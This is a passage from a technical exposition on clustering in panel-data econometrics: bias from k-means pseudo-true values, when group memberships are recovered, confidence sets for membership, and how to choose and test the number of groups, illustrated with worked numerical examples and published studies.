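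The estimated means still converge, but usually to the wrong values. Pollard proved in 1981 that the k-means centres of a random sample of units converge to the centres that minimise the expected squared distance in an infinite population. These limits, called pseudo-true values, exist whether or not the population has groups. In 1982 Pollard showed that the centres are approximately normal around these limits, with standard errors proportional to 1/√N. Bonhomme and Manresa describe how both results extend to panels with regressors.

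Pseudo-true values satisfy a simple condition: each centre is the average of all the estimates that are closer to it than to any other centre. With one slope and two groups, the centres m₁ < m₂ solve

m₁ = E(b̂_i | b̂_i < (m₁ + m₂)/2) and m₂ = E(b̂_i | b̂_i > (m₁ + m₂)/2).

Suppose the two groups are equally large, their true slopes are −b and +b, and every estimate has a normal error with standard deviation s. By symmetry the boundary is at zero. The upper centre is the average of the positive estimates, which equals the average absolute value of all the estimates:

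m = E|b̂_i| = b(1 − 2Φ(−b/s)) + s√(2/π) exp(−b²/(2s²)).

Here Φ is the standard normal distribution function, so Φ(−b/s) is the share of units on the wrong side of the boundary. The first term is the average true slope of the units in the upper estimated group, and the second is their average estimation error. With b = s, the terms are 0.683s and 0.484s, so the centre is at 1.17s instead of s. With b = 0 there are no groups, but the formula puts the centre at 0.80s instead of zero, the artefact already seen with intercepts.

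The table gives the results for other distances between the groups, with all slopes in multiples of s.

| True slope, b/s | Misclassified | Average true slope in upper group | Average error in upper group | Estimated centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no groups | 0 | 0.798 | 0.798 |
| 0.5 | 30.9% | 0.191 | 0.704 | 0.896 |
| 1 | 15.9% | 0.683 | 0.484 | 1.167 |
| 2 | 2.3% | 1.909 | 0.108 | 2.017 |
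| 3 | 0.1% | 2.992 | 0.009 | 3.001 |

Misclassified units pull the average true slope of a group towards zero. But k-means also sorts units by their estimation errors, so units with positive errors tend to end up in the upper group and raise its centre. In this example the second effect is always larger, so the estimated centres are too far apart.

For cities with slopes of 0.2 and 0.7, b is 0.25 and s is 1/√T. With 16 periods, b equals s, and the estimated centres converge to 0.16 and 0.74. Increasing the number of cities from ten thousand to a million would make these estimates more precise but would not remove the error. The estimated means can be consistent even when some units are misclassified. With 64 periods, the centres are at 0.198 and 0.702, although 2.3% of the cities are still in the wrong group.

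The exaggeration matters for forecasts. With b = s, the units in the upper estimated group have an average true slope of 0.68s, but using the centre as the slope for each unit gives 1.17s, which is 71% larger.

Real data can show a similar pattern. Patton and Weller used k-means to sort 24 car manufacturers into two groups by attributes such as the weight and horsepower of their 1970 to 1975 models. When they compared the same groups on models from 1976 to 1982, the gap was smaller for every attribute. Selection on noise would produce this result, but the manufacturers may also have become more alike.

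Standard errors that treat the estimated group memberships as known ignore a feedback between the group boundaries and the group means. If the boundary between two groups moves up, the units it passes join the lower group. This raises both group means, which moves the boundary up further. In the example with b = s, Bonhomme and Manresa's formula for a fixed number of periods accounts for this feedback and gives a standard error about 1.8 times as large. They also suggest a bootstrap that resamples whole units. Both methods measure uncertainty around the pseudo-true value, so neither gives a valid confidence interval for the true group mean in a short panel.

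Pollard's results also require the best centres to be unique, which can fail when there are no groups. Suppose every unit has the same two coefficients, and the estimates have independent normal errors with equal variance. The estimates form a round cloud, and k-means with two groups can cut it equally well in any direction. Bonhomme and Manresa give an equivalent example, in which the best centres lie on a circle of known radius but can be anywhere on it. Two samples from the same population could then give completely different groups.

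### Fast convergence with some units misclassified

Consistent estimates of the group means can still converge slowly. If the noise were independent and the forecaster knew the memberships, a group of 100 cities observed for 60 quarters would provide 6,000 observations for estimating its mean. With N cities and T quarters, the standard error would fall like 1/√(NT), the root-NT rate. Most theorems that establish this rate for estimated groups rely on the assumption that every unit's noise variance stays below a fixed bound, which makes every unit easy to classify in a long enough panel.

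Dzemski and Okui found this assumption unrealistic, because many panels are short and some units are very noisy. They study the model

y_it = μ_{g_i} + σ_i v_it,

where μ_g is the intercept of group g, v_it is noise with variance 1, and σ_i can differ across units and grow with the panel. Least squares in this model is the same as k-means on the units' averages over time. For consistency, Dzemski and Okui require the average of σ_i² to grow more slowly than T. This is the premise of accuracy on average, since the average of σ_i²/T is the expected value of D.

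For the root-NT rate they divide the units by their noise. Units with

σ_i ≤ (c/140)√(T/log N)

are all in the correct group with a probability that goes to one. Any number of the other units may be misclassified. Let k be the number of these noisier units and σ̄² their average noise variance. The theorem requires

(k/N) × max{√(NT), √(Nσ̄²)} → 0.

The condition comes from comparing two sources of error. Placing k units in the wrong group shifts a group mean by an amount of order k/N. This shift is negligible relative to a standard error of order 1/√(NT) only if k is small compared with √(N/T). The second term in the maximum comes from the same comparison for the noise these units add. Under these and some further conditions, the estimated intercepts are approximately normal around the true ones and converge at the same rate as if the memberships were known.

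The condition allows only a few units to be this noisy. In the house-price panel, √(N/T) is √(362/60) = 2.5, so k would have to be well below 2.5. For a panel of 20,000 firms over 20 years, √(N/T) is √1,000 = 32, or 0.16% of the firms. These numbers are only a guide because the condition is asymptotic and sets no exact cap on k for a given panel. The theorem is therefore most useful for panels with many more units than periods, but T must also be large enough to classify the other units correctly.

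The threshold for σ_i is too strict to be a practical rule for finding the noisy units. With a gap of 0.5 between the groups, 362 units and a noise standard deviation of 1, a unit would need about 460,000 periods to meet it. The constant 140 comes from loose inequalities in the proof, and k-means can classify units correctly in far shorter panels.

The condition is also sufficient but not necessary, because it does not account for the partial cancellation of the two errors in the table. With b = 2s, misclassification lowers the upper centre by 0.091s and selection on noise raises it by 0.108s, which leaves a net error of 0.017s.

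Simulations by Bonhomme and Manresa show that the share of misclassified units is a poor guide to the accuracy of the coefficients. They based the simulated panels on their data for 90 countries over seven periods and estimated a slope on lagged democracy common to all groups. With ten groups, 35% of the countries were in the wrong group, but the estimated slope averaged 0.286 against a true value of 0.277. With five groups, only 9% were in the wrong group, but the estimated slope averaged 0.339 against a true value of 0.255. The standard errors were less accurate with ten groups, where the usual formula gave 0.037 on average but the estimates had a standard deviation of 0.059.

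Dzemski and Okui's theorem also requires that the noise not be too strongly correlated across units. If all cities in a group share a shock, averaging over more cities does not remove it, so the standard error falls only like 1/√T. The means are still consistent, but the extra cities add little precision.

The theorem covers only group-specific intercepts. Dzemski and Okui expect a similar result for regressions with group-specific slopes, under more complicated conditions, but leave the proof to future work. Bonhomme and Manresa obtain the root-NT rate for such slopes, but under conditions that ensure every unit is assigned to the correct group in the limit.

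## When each unit's group is recovered correctly

Accurate group means are little use to a city that k-means has put in the wrong group. The claim that clustering "recovers the groups" can mean three things, which need very different amounts of data:

- Single-unit accuracy: the probability of misclassifying any given unit goes to zero.
- A vanishing error share: the proportion of misclassified units goes to zero.
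- Full recovery: the probability that all N units are in their correct groups goes to one.

The expected share of misclassified units is the average of the units' error probabilities, so it goes to zero if that average does. Full recovery, where every unit is classified correctly, is much harder. If each of 20,000 firms independently has a 0.1% chance of misclassification, the expected error share is only 0.1%, but that is about 20 firms in the wrong group, and the chance that none is wrong is about two in a billion. *Strong Consistency of Spectral Clustering for Stochastic Block Models* (Su, Wang and Zhang, 2019) calls a vanishing error share weak consistency and full recovery strong consistency.

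### The error probability for one unit

Suppose two groups have slopes θ_1 and θ_2, with a gap d = θ_2 − θ_1 > 0. The only regressor has mean zero and variance 1, so its squares sum to T, and the noise is normal with standard deviation s. Take the group means as known, and consider a unit in group 1. Its residuals are e_it under the correct slope and e_it − d x_it under the wrong one, so least squares misclassifies it if

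Σ_t (e_it − d x_it)² < Σ_t e_it².

Expanding the square and cancelling gives

(1/T) Σ_t x_it e_it > d/2.

The left side is the error in the unit's own slope estimate, which has a standard deviation of s/√T. The unit therefore goes to the wrong group when its estimate falls beyond the midpoint between the two slopes, and the probability of this is

P(misclassified) = Φ(−d√T/(2s)).

By symmetry, the formula is the same for a unit in group 2. Halving the gap quadruples the number of periods needed for the same error rate. The number of units does not appear in the formula, because other units only help to estimate the group means, which are assumed to be known.

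The table uses the earlier slopes of 0.2 and 0.7 and a noise standard deviation of 1. The last two columns also assume independent noise across units.

| Periods (T) | One unit misclassified | Expected errors, 362 units | All 362 correct | All 20,000 correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 10.6% | 38 | below 0.001% | below 0.001% |
| 60 | 2.6% | 9.6 | 0.006% | below 0.001% |
| 100 | 0.62% | 2.2 | 10% | below 0.001% |
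| 150 | 0.11% | 0.40 | 67% | below 0.001% |
| 200 | 0.020% | 0.07 | 93% | 1.7% |
| 300 | 0.0007% | 0.003 | 99.7% | 86% |

A panel the size of the house-price data, with 362 areas and 60 quarters, would have about ten areas in the wrong group. If neighbouring areas share shocks, the expected number of errors stays the same, but the errors tend to occur together, so the chance of having none is higher than in the table.

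The same derivation works for panel clusterwise regression with several regressors. Let f_i be the root-mean-square difference between unit i's fitted values under the two groups. The error probability is then Φ(−f_i√T/(2σ_i)), so units with volatile regressors and little noise are easiest to classify. With more than two groups, the error probability is at most the sum of these terms over the wrong groups.

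### Why full recovery needs T to outgrow log N

The probability that at least one unit is wrong is at most the sum of the individual error probabilities. Since Φ(−z) is at most half of exp(−z²/2) for positive z,

P(at least one error) ≤ N Φ(−d√T/(2s)) ≤ ½ exp(log N − d²T/(8s²)).

The bound goes to zero if T grows faster than log N, and it holds for any correlation in the noise across units. If the noise is independent across units and T stays below c(8s²/d²) log N for some fixed c < 1, the expected number of errors grows without limit and full recovery fails.

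In the example, 8s²/d² is 32, so the threshold is 189 periods for 362 units and 317 periods for 20,000. A 95% chance of full recovery requires 211 periods with 362 units, 281 with ten times as many units and 351 with a hundred times as many, so each tenfold increase in units adds only about 70 periods.

The logarithm depends on the noise having light tails, which make large average errors exponentially unlikely as T grows. Dzemski and Okui, in their work on convergence rates, allow sub-exponential noise, such as chi-squared noise, whose tails fall at least as fast as those of an exponential distribution. They show that the largest time average of standardised noise among N units is below 14√(log N/T) with probability at least 1 − 3/N. If we know only that the noise has a finite fourth moment, the bound on each unit's error probability falls like 1/T², and the same argument needs T to outgrow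 √N. A hundred times as many units would then need ten times as many periods.

### A condition for k-means on any estimates

K-means has to find the group means from the same noisy estimates that it classifies. In their network paper, Su and colleagues prove a theorem that covers this case. They use it to group the nodes of a network, but it applies to k-means on any estimates b̂_i, including regression coefficients. Let δ be the largest estimation error of any unit, d the smallest gap between true group means, p the smallest group's share of the units, and M an upper bound on the length of the group means. K-means then classifies every unit correctly in large samples if

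2δ + 16 G^(1/4) √(Mδ/p) ≤ d.

The proof first shows that each true mean has an estimated centre within a distance H. A unit's estimate is then at most δ + H from the centre near its own group's mean and at least d − δ − H from every other centre. K-means therefore puts the unit in the right group if 2δ + 2H < d, which the condition ensures.

The largest error δ must be small relative to the gap, but it does not have to go to zero, so k-means can recover every group from slightly biased estimates. But a single very noisy unit can violate the condition, even when the panel is large enough that the average squared error, and hence the error in the group means, is small.

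The constants are very conservative. Shifting all the slopes by the same amount doesn't change the k-means groups, so we can shift the example's slopes to −0.25 and 0.25. With equal groups, the condition then requires δ ≤ 0.0014, although if the means were known, errors just below 0.25 would still leave every unit in the right group. Su and colleagues also study a version of k-means that minimises the sum of distances instead of squared distances. This version requires only 15δ ≤ pd, or δ ≤ 0.017 in the example.

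For ordinary k-means, the earlier consistency argument gives a looser condition than either of these. The average squared error D is at most δ², so the estimated centres lie within 2δ/√p of the true means, and every unit is correct if

2δ(1 + 2/√p) < d.

This allows δ up to 0.065. All three conditions guard against the worst possible pattern of errors across units. When errors are random, they partly cancel in the group means, so much shorter panels can be enough.

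### Rates for the pseudo-threshold method

Lin and Ng derive error rates for their pseudo-threshold method, which sorts the units and looks for the best place to cut the list. They let the gap between the two slopes shrink like T^(−u), where 0 ≤ u < ½.

Suppose first that the forecaster observes a variable that orders the units perfectly, so that only the cutoff between groups is unknown. The number of misclassified units is then of order T^(−1+2u), or 1/T for a fixed gap. Since this number is an integer, it must eventually equal zero as it shrinks, which means every unit is classified correctly. Full recovery is possible because all N units help to locate the cutoff.

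In practice the forecaster sorts units by their estimated slopes, and noise in these estimates puts some units where no cut can classify them correctly. Lin and Ng's bound on the share of misclassified units is then of order T^(−1/2+u), or 1/√T for a fixed gap. This share approaches zero, but the bound allows the number of errors to grow if N grows faster than √T. If the forecaster also weights the residuals by estimated noise variances, the result for a fixed gap requires N to grow more slowly than T³, because each estimated variance adds error.

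### Lin and Ng's simulations

Lin and Ng simulated panels with 20, 100, 500 or 1,000 units and either 20 or 200 periods. Two thirds of the units had a slope of 0.7 and the rest had a slope of 1. Each unit had its own intercept and a noise variance between 1 and 3. They drew the variance of each unit's regressor from a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, so in many units the regressor varied little. They ran each design 1,000 times.

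K-means and the two threshold methods performed similarly. They classified about 60% of units correctly with 20 periods and about 80% with 200, and the number of units hardly affected accuracy. With 20 periods, they did worse than putting every unit in the larger group, which would be right for 67% of units. The methods made more errors when there were three groups, with slopes of 0.7, 1 and 1.3.

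The misclassification formula accounts for most of this. With a noise variance of 2 and a regressor variance of 1, it predicts 68% correct at T = 20 and 93% at T = 200. But in the simulations the regressor's standard deviation was distributed like the absolute value of a standard normal variable. Averaging the formula over that distribution gives

share correct = ½ + arctan(d√T/(2s))/π,

which is 64% at T = 20 and 81% at T = 200. Estimating the intercepts and the group means probably explains some of the remaining difference.

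This average improves slowly because some units' regressors barely vary, and the error share falls only in proportion to 1/√T. Reaching 95% correct would take about 3,500 periods, compared with about 240 if every regressor had a variance of 1. A forecaster should therefore check how much each unit's regressors vary as well as how long the panel is.

### When one group is tiny

The usual theorems on full recovery assume that every group keeps a fixed share of the units. Applied work often finds much smaller groups. Nishi (2025), in *K-Means Panel Data Clustering in the Presence of Small Groups*, cites a study of stock returns with one group of 2,616 units and another of 19, and a study of economic growth with one group of 47 countries and another of two.

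Nishi lets the size of the smallest group grow like N^a. With a = 1 the group keeps a fixed share, and with a = 0 it keeps a fixed number of members. If a is at least ½, least squares needs only a mild condition, under which N can grow like some fixed power of T. If a is below ½, the theorem requires

N^(1−2a)/T → 0.

For a = ¼, T must outgrow √N. For a group with a fixed number of members, T must outgrow N itself.

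The requirement comes from the way least squares averages over units. The average squared gap in fitted values, which the earlier consistency proof relies on, is at most of order 1/√(NT). A group with N_g members makes up only N_g/N of this average, so the bound on the squared error of its own mean is N/N_g times larger:

(N/N_g) × 1/√(NT) = √(N/(N_g²T)).

If this does not go to zero, the proof no longer guarantees that any estimated mean is close to the small group's true mean. Least squares could then split a large group instead, as k-means did in the earlier example where one group had 1% of the cities. For each large group, the same bound still guarantees that an estimated mean is close to the true mean.

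If T is long enough, every unit's group is recovered correctly, even when groups are tiny. Each group's coefficient estimates are then approximately normal, with standard errors proportional to 1/√(N_gT), so the coefficients of a two-unit group are estimated about as precisely as those of a single unit observed for twice as many periods. In the grouped fixed effects model, the smallest group must also keep growing so that the estimate of its intercept in each period becomes precise.

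Nishi's condition is sufficient for these results, but breaking it does not always cause failure. In simulations with three groups and 60, 90 or 120 units, the smallest group had as few as two members. With 10 periods, adding units made full recovery less likely, whatever the size of the smallest group. It could also make the smallest group's coefficients less accurate, and the errors were largest with 120 units and a group of two. With 20 periods, least squares recovered every unit's group in almost all runs. However, the design was easy because the nearest groups' coefficient vectors were 2.2 noise standard deviations apart, compared with 0.5 in the example with slopes of 0.2 and 0.7.

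Nishi also grouped 417 Japanese firms by how their sales growth responded to leverage, total assets and four other variables from 2005 to 2020, which gave groups of 320, 94 and 3 firms. The firms in the smallest group were all metal producers, and their coefficient on the logarithm of total assets was more than 40 times that of the largest group. For the smallest group, N/N_g² is 417/9 ≈ 46, about three times the 16 years of data. The condition is asymptotic, so it sets no exact cut-off, but with a ratio this high the theorem gives little reason to believe that the three firms form a real group.

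### Confidence sets for membership

Correctly recovering every unit's group is unlikely in many panels of ordinary length. A forecaster can instead report which groups each unit might belong to, using the method Dzemski and Okui (2018) developed in *Confidence Set for Group Membership*. In large samples, a 95% unit-wise set contains the unit's true group with at least 95% probability. A joint set covers the true groups of all N units at once with the chosen probability.

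To test whether unit i belongs to group g rather than h, the method computes for each period

m_it(g,h) = ½[(y_it − x_it′θ̂_g)² − (y_it − x_it′θ̂_h)² + (x_it′(θ̂_g − θ̂_h))²].

The first two terms compare the fit of the two groups. If g is the true group and the coefficients are known, the third term offsets g's expected advantage, and m_it reduces to −e_it x_it′(θ_g − θ_h), which has mean zero. If h is the true group, the mean is positive. The average of m_it over time, divided by its standard error, is therefore a one-sided t-statistic. The method computes it for every alternative h and rejects g if the largest value exceeds a critical value. The confidence set contains every group that is not rejected, plus the estimated group, so it is never empty.

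With two groups and one regressor, this is a test of whether the unit's slope lies beyond that of group g, in the direction of the other group. With the earlier slopes of 0.2 and 0.7, T = 25 and a known noise standard deviation of 1, each estimate has a standard error of 0.2. At the 95% level, the set includes the lower group if the estimate is below 0.53 and the upper group if it is above 0.37. For a unit from the lower group, the set contains only the correct group 80% of the time, both groups 15% of the time, and only the wrong group 5% of the time. Least squares misclassifies 10.6% of units in this example, so the set still includes the true group for about half of the misclassified units.

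Dzemski and Okui construct a joint confidence set by combining the unit-wise sets, after dividing the allowed error probability by N. This avoids testing all G^N possible groupings. The Bonferroni correction is valid for any correlation across units. If the units are independent, it makes the joint set only slightly wider than necessary. With a 90% target and at least eight units, coverage is then about half a percentage point above the target.

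Covering all the units at once still makes each unit's set much larger. With 362 units, the critical value rises from 1.64 to 3.64. In the two-group example, the joint 95% set then contains the correct group alone for just 13% of units at T = 25, 59% at T = 60 and 91% at T = 100.

If noise differs widely across units, Dzemski and Okui suggest leaving units with obvious memberships out of the correction. This has a limited effect when N is large. Removing half of the 362 units would lower the critical value only to about 3.45.

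Dzemski and Okui applied the joint sets to the data on income and democracy. With four groups, the sets separated the two most extreme groups but could not rule out every misclassification. They warn that ordinary t-tests comparing estimated groups may not be valid in such cases, because the groups may contain the wrong countries.

The method assumes the number of groups is known and needs reasonably precise estimates of the group coefficients. The number of time periods, T, can be small relative to the number of units, N. One version requires only that log N grow more slowly than the cube root of T.

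### Intervals for one unit's coefficients

A forecaster may care less about a city's label than about its slope. If the group is certain, the confidence interval for the group mean is also an interval for the city. If it is not, the error in the city's coefficient has two parts:

θ̂_ĝ − θ_g = (θ̂_g − θ_g) + (θ̂_ĝ − θ̂_g),

where g is the city's true group and ĝ its estimated group. The usual standard error covers only the first part. Nishi and Okui (2026), in *Inference methods for unit-specific coefficients in panel data models*, use the membership sets to account for the second part too.

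Their minimum-t method splits the allowed error probability between the unit's group membership and the group's mean. For a 90% interval, it can start with a 95% membership set and compute a 95% interval for the mean of each group in that set. The final interval is the union of these intervals. It misses the true coefficient only if the membership set omits the true group or the true group's interval omits its mean. Each happens at most 5% of the time in large samples, so the final interval misses the coefficient at most 10% of the time.

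The union can have gaps. A forecaster who prefers an unbroken interval can use the bias-correction method, which takes the range from the lowest to the highest estimated mean in the membership set and extends both ends using the largest standard error among those groups.

For example, suppose a unit might belong to either group, and the estimated means of 0.2 and 0.7 each have a standard error of 0.02. The unit's own estimate is 0.4, with a standard error of 0.2. The methods give these 90% intervals:

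| Method | Interval | Total length |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated group only | 0.17 to 0.23 | 0.07 |
| Minimum-t | 0.16 to 0.24 and 0.66 to 0.74 | 0.16 |
| Bias correction | 0.16 to 0.74 | 0.58 |
| Unit's own regression | 0.07 to 0.73 | 0.66 |

As the number of units grows, the minimum-t interval shrinks at the rate 1/√(NT), while the interval from the unit's own regression shrinks only at the rate 1/√T. The bias-corrected interval may not shrink at all if the unit's membership stays uncertain.

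Nishi and Okui compared the four methods in simulations with four groups, 80 periods and 40, 80 or 160 units. Intervals based only on the estimated group were the shortest, but they contained the true coefficient far less than 90% of the time for units with moderate or large noise. Intervals from each unit's own regression had about the right coverage but were long for noisy units. The minimum-t intervals were the second shortest on average. They missed the true coefficient too often for some low-noise units in the 40-unit panels, but not in the larger panels. The bias-corrected intervals were usually wider than necessary, and with 40 units they were about as long as those from each unit's own regression.

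The difference matters in their study of minimum wages and restaurant employment in the 50 US states and the District of Columbia. The four groups had estimated elasticities of 0.55, −0.03, 0.06 and −0.25, so in the last group a 1% higher minimum wage was associated with 0.25% lower employment. The 95% membership sets contained a single group for 29 of the 51, but all four groups for Hawaii, Nevada and the District of Columbia.

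Ignoring the uncertainty about group membership would give Colorado, Utah, Nebraska and South Dakota significant negative effects. All four were placed in the group with an elasticity of −0.25, but their membership sets also included the group at 0.06. For Colorado and Utah, the rounded estimates give a minimum-t interval made up of two ranges, about −0.33 to −0.17 and −0.02 to 0.14. The second range contains zero, so the effect is no longer significant. Separate state regressions could not be run here, because the minimum wage hardly varied between counties of the same state and the model's time effects absorbed its changes.

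The gap in such an interval depends on the assumption of exact groups. If Utah's true elasticity were −0.1, between two group means, the minimum-t interval would exclude it even though Utah's own data did not rule it out. The bias-corrected interval would still contain −0.1, so that interval is safer if the groups may only approximate continuous differences between units.

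## Choosing the number of groups and testing whether groups exist

Most results on estimated group means and memberships assume that the forecaster has chosen the correct number of groups, G. In practice G is unknown, and it may be one, in which case there are no groups to find.

### Why more groups always fit better

The sum of squared residuals can't determine the number of groups on its own, because adding a group never raises it. If one unit in the best division into G groups moves to a new group by itself, its own regression fits its data at least as well as the old group's coefficients did, and every other unit can keep its coefficients. In the six-city example, the sum of squared distances is 0.388 with one group, 0.070 with two, 0.032 with three and zero with six.

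Extra groups improve the fit even when every unit has the same coefficients, because k-means then sorts the units by their estimation errors. With one regressor and normal noise of variance σ², splitting a homogeneous panel into two groups lowers the average squared residual by about 0.64σ²/T, and adding units doesn't reduce this gain.

### Information criteria

An information criterion adds a penalty that rises with G, and the forecaster picks the G with the lowest total. Su and colleagues use this one with Classifier-Lasso:

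IC(G) = ln σ̂²(G) + ρKG,  with ρ = 2/(3√(NT)).

Here σ̂²(G) is the average squared residual with G groups, and KG is the number of group coefficients. Adding a group lowers the criterion only if it reduces log σ̂²(G) by more than ρK.

Suppose the separate regressions for the six cities leave a sum of squared residuals of 234, its expected value when the noise variance is 1. With 240 observations and one regressor, each group adds a penalty of 0.043.

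| Groups | Sum of squared residuals | ln σ̂² | Penalty | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 249.5 | 0.039 | 0.043 | 0.082 |
| 2 | 236.8 | −0.013 | 0.086 | 0.073 |
| 3 | 235.3 | −0.020 | 0.129 | 0.109 |

The criterion is lowest at two groups, the true number.

The penalty has to shrink as the panel grows, or the criterion could miss real groups. But it must stay larger than the gain in fit from sorting units by noise in their estimated coefficients. This can fail in a panel with many more units than periods, because the penalty falls with N and the gain doesn't. Suppose a panel has 362 units, 60 periods, one regressor and no groups. A second group lowers ln σ̂² by about 0.011, while the penalty is only 0.0045, so the criterion favours two groups. With five regressors the penalty is 0.023, but the best two-way split still lowers ln σ̂² by only a little over 0.011, so the criterion correctly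 favours one group.

Simulations confirm that an information criterion can select too many groups. In *Conditional Selective Inference for the Selected Groups in Panel Data*, Wan, Sun and Xu (2026) simulated panels with three groups and two regressors, and chose G with the criterion from *Identification and estimation in panel models with overspecified number of groups* (Liu, Schick and colleagues, 2018). With 100 units, 15 periods and normal noise, the criterion selected more than three groups in 497 of 500 runs. This happened less often with 50 periods, but was still common enough to matter.

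### A sequence of tests

Lu and Su (2017), in *Determining the number of groups in latent panel structures*, replace the penalty with a series of hypothesis tests:

1. Estimate the model with G groups, starting at G = 1, and compute each unit's residuals.
2. Regress each unit's residuals on its own regressors.
3. If the regressors explain more of the residuals than noise would allow, reject G groups and repeat with G + 1. Otherwise, stop.

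With the right groups, the residuals are nearly pure noise, which the regressors can't predict. If an estimated group combines units with different slopes, part of each unit's response to its regressors stays in the residuals.

With all variables measured as deviations from the unit's averages, the statistic adds up the sums of squares that these regressions explain:

LM(G) = Σ_i û_i′X_i(X_i′X_i)⁻¹X_i′û_i,

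where û_i is the column of unit i's residuals. Regressing û_i on X_i gives the coefficients b̂_i − θ̂_{ĝ_i}, so LM(G) equals the weighted sum of squared distances that panel clusterwise regression minimises. If G is right and the noise variance is σ², each unit contributes about Kσ² on average. Lu and Su subtract an estimate of this expected value and divide by an estimate of the standard deviation. When all units have the same noise variance, the result is close to

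J(G) = √N (LM(G)/(Nσ²) − K) / √(2K).

In a large panel with G true groups, J(G) approximately follows a standard normal distribution, and large positive values are evidence for more than G groups. For the six cities, J(1) = 2.75 and J(2) = −0.92. The 5% critical value is 1.64, so the tests reject one group and stop at two. However, six units are far too few for the normal approximation to be reliable.

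The test allows lagged outcomes and noise whose variance changes over time. It requires independent units, noise that past data cannot predict, large N and T, and an estimator that puts every unit in its correct group in the limit. If the estimator misclassifies many units, the distances in LM(G) are too small, because the groups are formed to minimise those distances. The sequence of tests can then stop too early. Lu and Su warn that the test may be unreliable when T is small, when there are many groups relative to N, or when the groups differ little.

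If the coefficients vary continuously, the test rejects every fixed G once the panel is large enough. Lu and Su therefore set a maximum number of groups in advance, eight in their simulations, and advise switching to a random-coefficient model if the test rejects that too. They use a significance level of 1/T, so the chance of adding a false group falls as the number of periods T grows.

In data on income and democracy in 74 countries, the test rejected equal slopes (p < 0.001) and stopped at three groups. Higher income was associated with more democracy in one group and less in the other two. An earlier study that assumed common slopes found no significant effect, possibly because it averaged effects of opposite sign.

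### Choosing G by forecast error

Someone who only wants good forecasts can choose G by forecast error. For each candidate G, they estimate the groups on the early part of the sample and forecast the later periods, then keep the G with the lowest average squared error. The test data should be later periods of the same units, because a unit left out of the estimation has no estimated group.

Extra groups do not automatically look better when judged by forecast error. In a homogeneous panel with one regressor of variance 1, a second group lowers the average squared residual in the estimation sample by 0.64σ²/T. It raises the expected squared forecast error by the same amount, because it puts each unit's coefficient about 0.80 standard errors from the true value.

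The best G for forecasting can be smaller than the true number of groups. Suppose two equally large groups have slopes that differ by one standard error of an individual estimate. K-means then puts 31% of units in the wrong group and exaggerates the gap between the groups. The excess MSFE is 0.71 times the squared standard error with two estimated groups and 0.25 times with full pooling. The sequential test would still reject a single group if the panel had enough units, because it is designed to find the true number.

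The MSFE often differs little between values of G. With 60 periods and no true groups, using two groups instead of one raises the MSFE by only 1% of the noise variance. This difference reaches twice its standard error only after about 1,500 independent forecasts. A panel of 362 areas provides that many in just over four quarters, but more would be needed if the areas share shocks.

The lowest error among several values of G also tends to underestimate future error, because a value can have the lowest error partly by chance. To judge the final method fairly, the forecaster needs a further period of data that was not used to choose G.

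### Too few groups or too many

Liu and colleagues show that setting G too high does not prevent consistent estimation. If G is at least the true number of groups, then

max_i ‖θ̂_{ĝ_i} − b_i‖ → 0 in probability as N and T grow.

So even the unit with the worst estimate gets nearly the right coefficients. The estimator may split a true group into several parts, but in a large panel it does not combine units from different true groups. If G is too small, some estimated group must combine units with different coefficients, and the resulting error never disappears.

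The theorem assumes independent units, separated groups that each keep a fixed share of the units, and thin-tailed data that depend only weakly on the distant past. N can grow much faster than T, since only log N has to grow more slowly than a certain power of T. The theorem also covers nonlinear models, such as regressions for yes-or-no outcomes. Liu and colleagues conclude that it is safe to set G slightly too high.

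This advice suits long panels better than short ones, because consistency doesn't guarantee that the error shrinks quickly. With 362 units that share the same slope, 60 periods, and noise and regressor variances of 1, fitting a single group gives a slope estimate with a standard error of 0.007. Fitting two groups gives estimates about 0.10 above and below the true slope, and only more periods can reduce that error.

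When the groups are far apart relative to the noise, having too few groups is much worse than having too many. With two equally large groups, slopes of 0.2 and 0.7, and 150 periods, merging the groups gives an excess MSFE of 0.0625, while splitting one of them in two gives an excess of only about 0.002. When the gap is no larger than the standard error of an individual estimate, having too few groups is better, as in the example where pooling gave better forecasts than using two groups.

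### Why the ordinary test of equal group means fails

One way to check whether groups exist is to run k-means and then test whether the group means are equal, usually with a Wald test. With one coefficient and two groups, the test divides the difference between the means by its standard error and squares the result. It is valid when the groups are fixed before anyone looks at the data. When Wan and colleagues assigned the first 40 of 100 identical units to one group and the rest to another, the p-values were spread evenly between 0 and 1, as they should be.

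When k-means forms the groups, the test fails because k-means has already separated units with high estimates from units with low ones. Suppose all N units have the same slope and each estimate has a standard error of s. The two centres end up about 1.6s apart. The usual formula gives this difference a standard error of 2s/√N, so the ratio is about

1.6s / (2s/√N) = 0.80√N.

With 120 units, the ratio is 8.7, far above the 5% critical value of 1.96. The number of periods cancels out, so a longer panel doesn't help, and more units make the problem worse.

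In Akgün and Okui's homogeneous example, where every slope is zero, the p-values of the ordinary test were concentrated near zero. The test also rejected too often when the hypothesis was only that one group's slope is zero, so reporting a single group's t-statistic instead of comparing groups does not avoid the problem.

They measured the problem in a second simulation, with 120 units, 20 periods and two regressors whose slopes were the same for all units. The table gives the share of runs in which each test wrongly rejected equality at the 5% level. The selective tests correct for the choice of groups.

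| Groups and test | Both slopes equal | Second slope equal |
|---|---|---|
| Groups fixed in advance, ordinary test | 5% | 6% |
| Two-step k-means, ordinary test | 100% | 100% |
| Panel clusterwise regression, ordinary test | 100% | 86% |
| Two-step k-means, selective test | 6% | 6% |
| Panel clusterwise regression, selective test | 7% | 6% |

The true difference in the second slope was zero. Ordinary 95% confidence intervals for this difference never contained zero after two-step k-means, and contained it 13% of the time after panel clusterwise regression.

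The three main ways to get a valid test are to avoid forming groups, to form them on separate data, and to correct for how they were formed. All three test whether coefficients are equal, and coefficients that vary continuously also lead to rejection, so a rejection does not prove that there are distinct groups.

### The dispersion test

Pesaran and Yamagata's test, published in 2008, asks whether the individual estimates are more spread out than estimation error can explain. It compares each unit with the pooled estimate, so it needs neither groups nor a value for G. With variables again in deviations from each unit's averages, the statistic is

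Δ = √N (S/N − K) / √(2K),  where S = Σ_i (b̂_i − b̃)′X_i′X_i(b̂_i − b̃)/σ̃_i².

Here b̃ is a pooled estimate that gives noisier units less weight, and σ̃_i² estimates unit i's noise variance from its residuals under common slopes. If the slopes are equal, each term of S approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with K degrees of freedom, which has mean K and variance 2K. The average of many such terms is close to normal, so Δ is approximately standard normal. For the six cities, where the noise variance is known to be 1, Δ equals J(1), which is 2.75.

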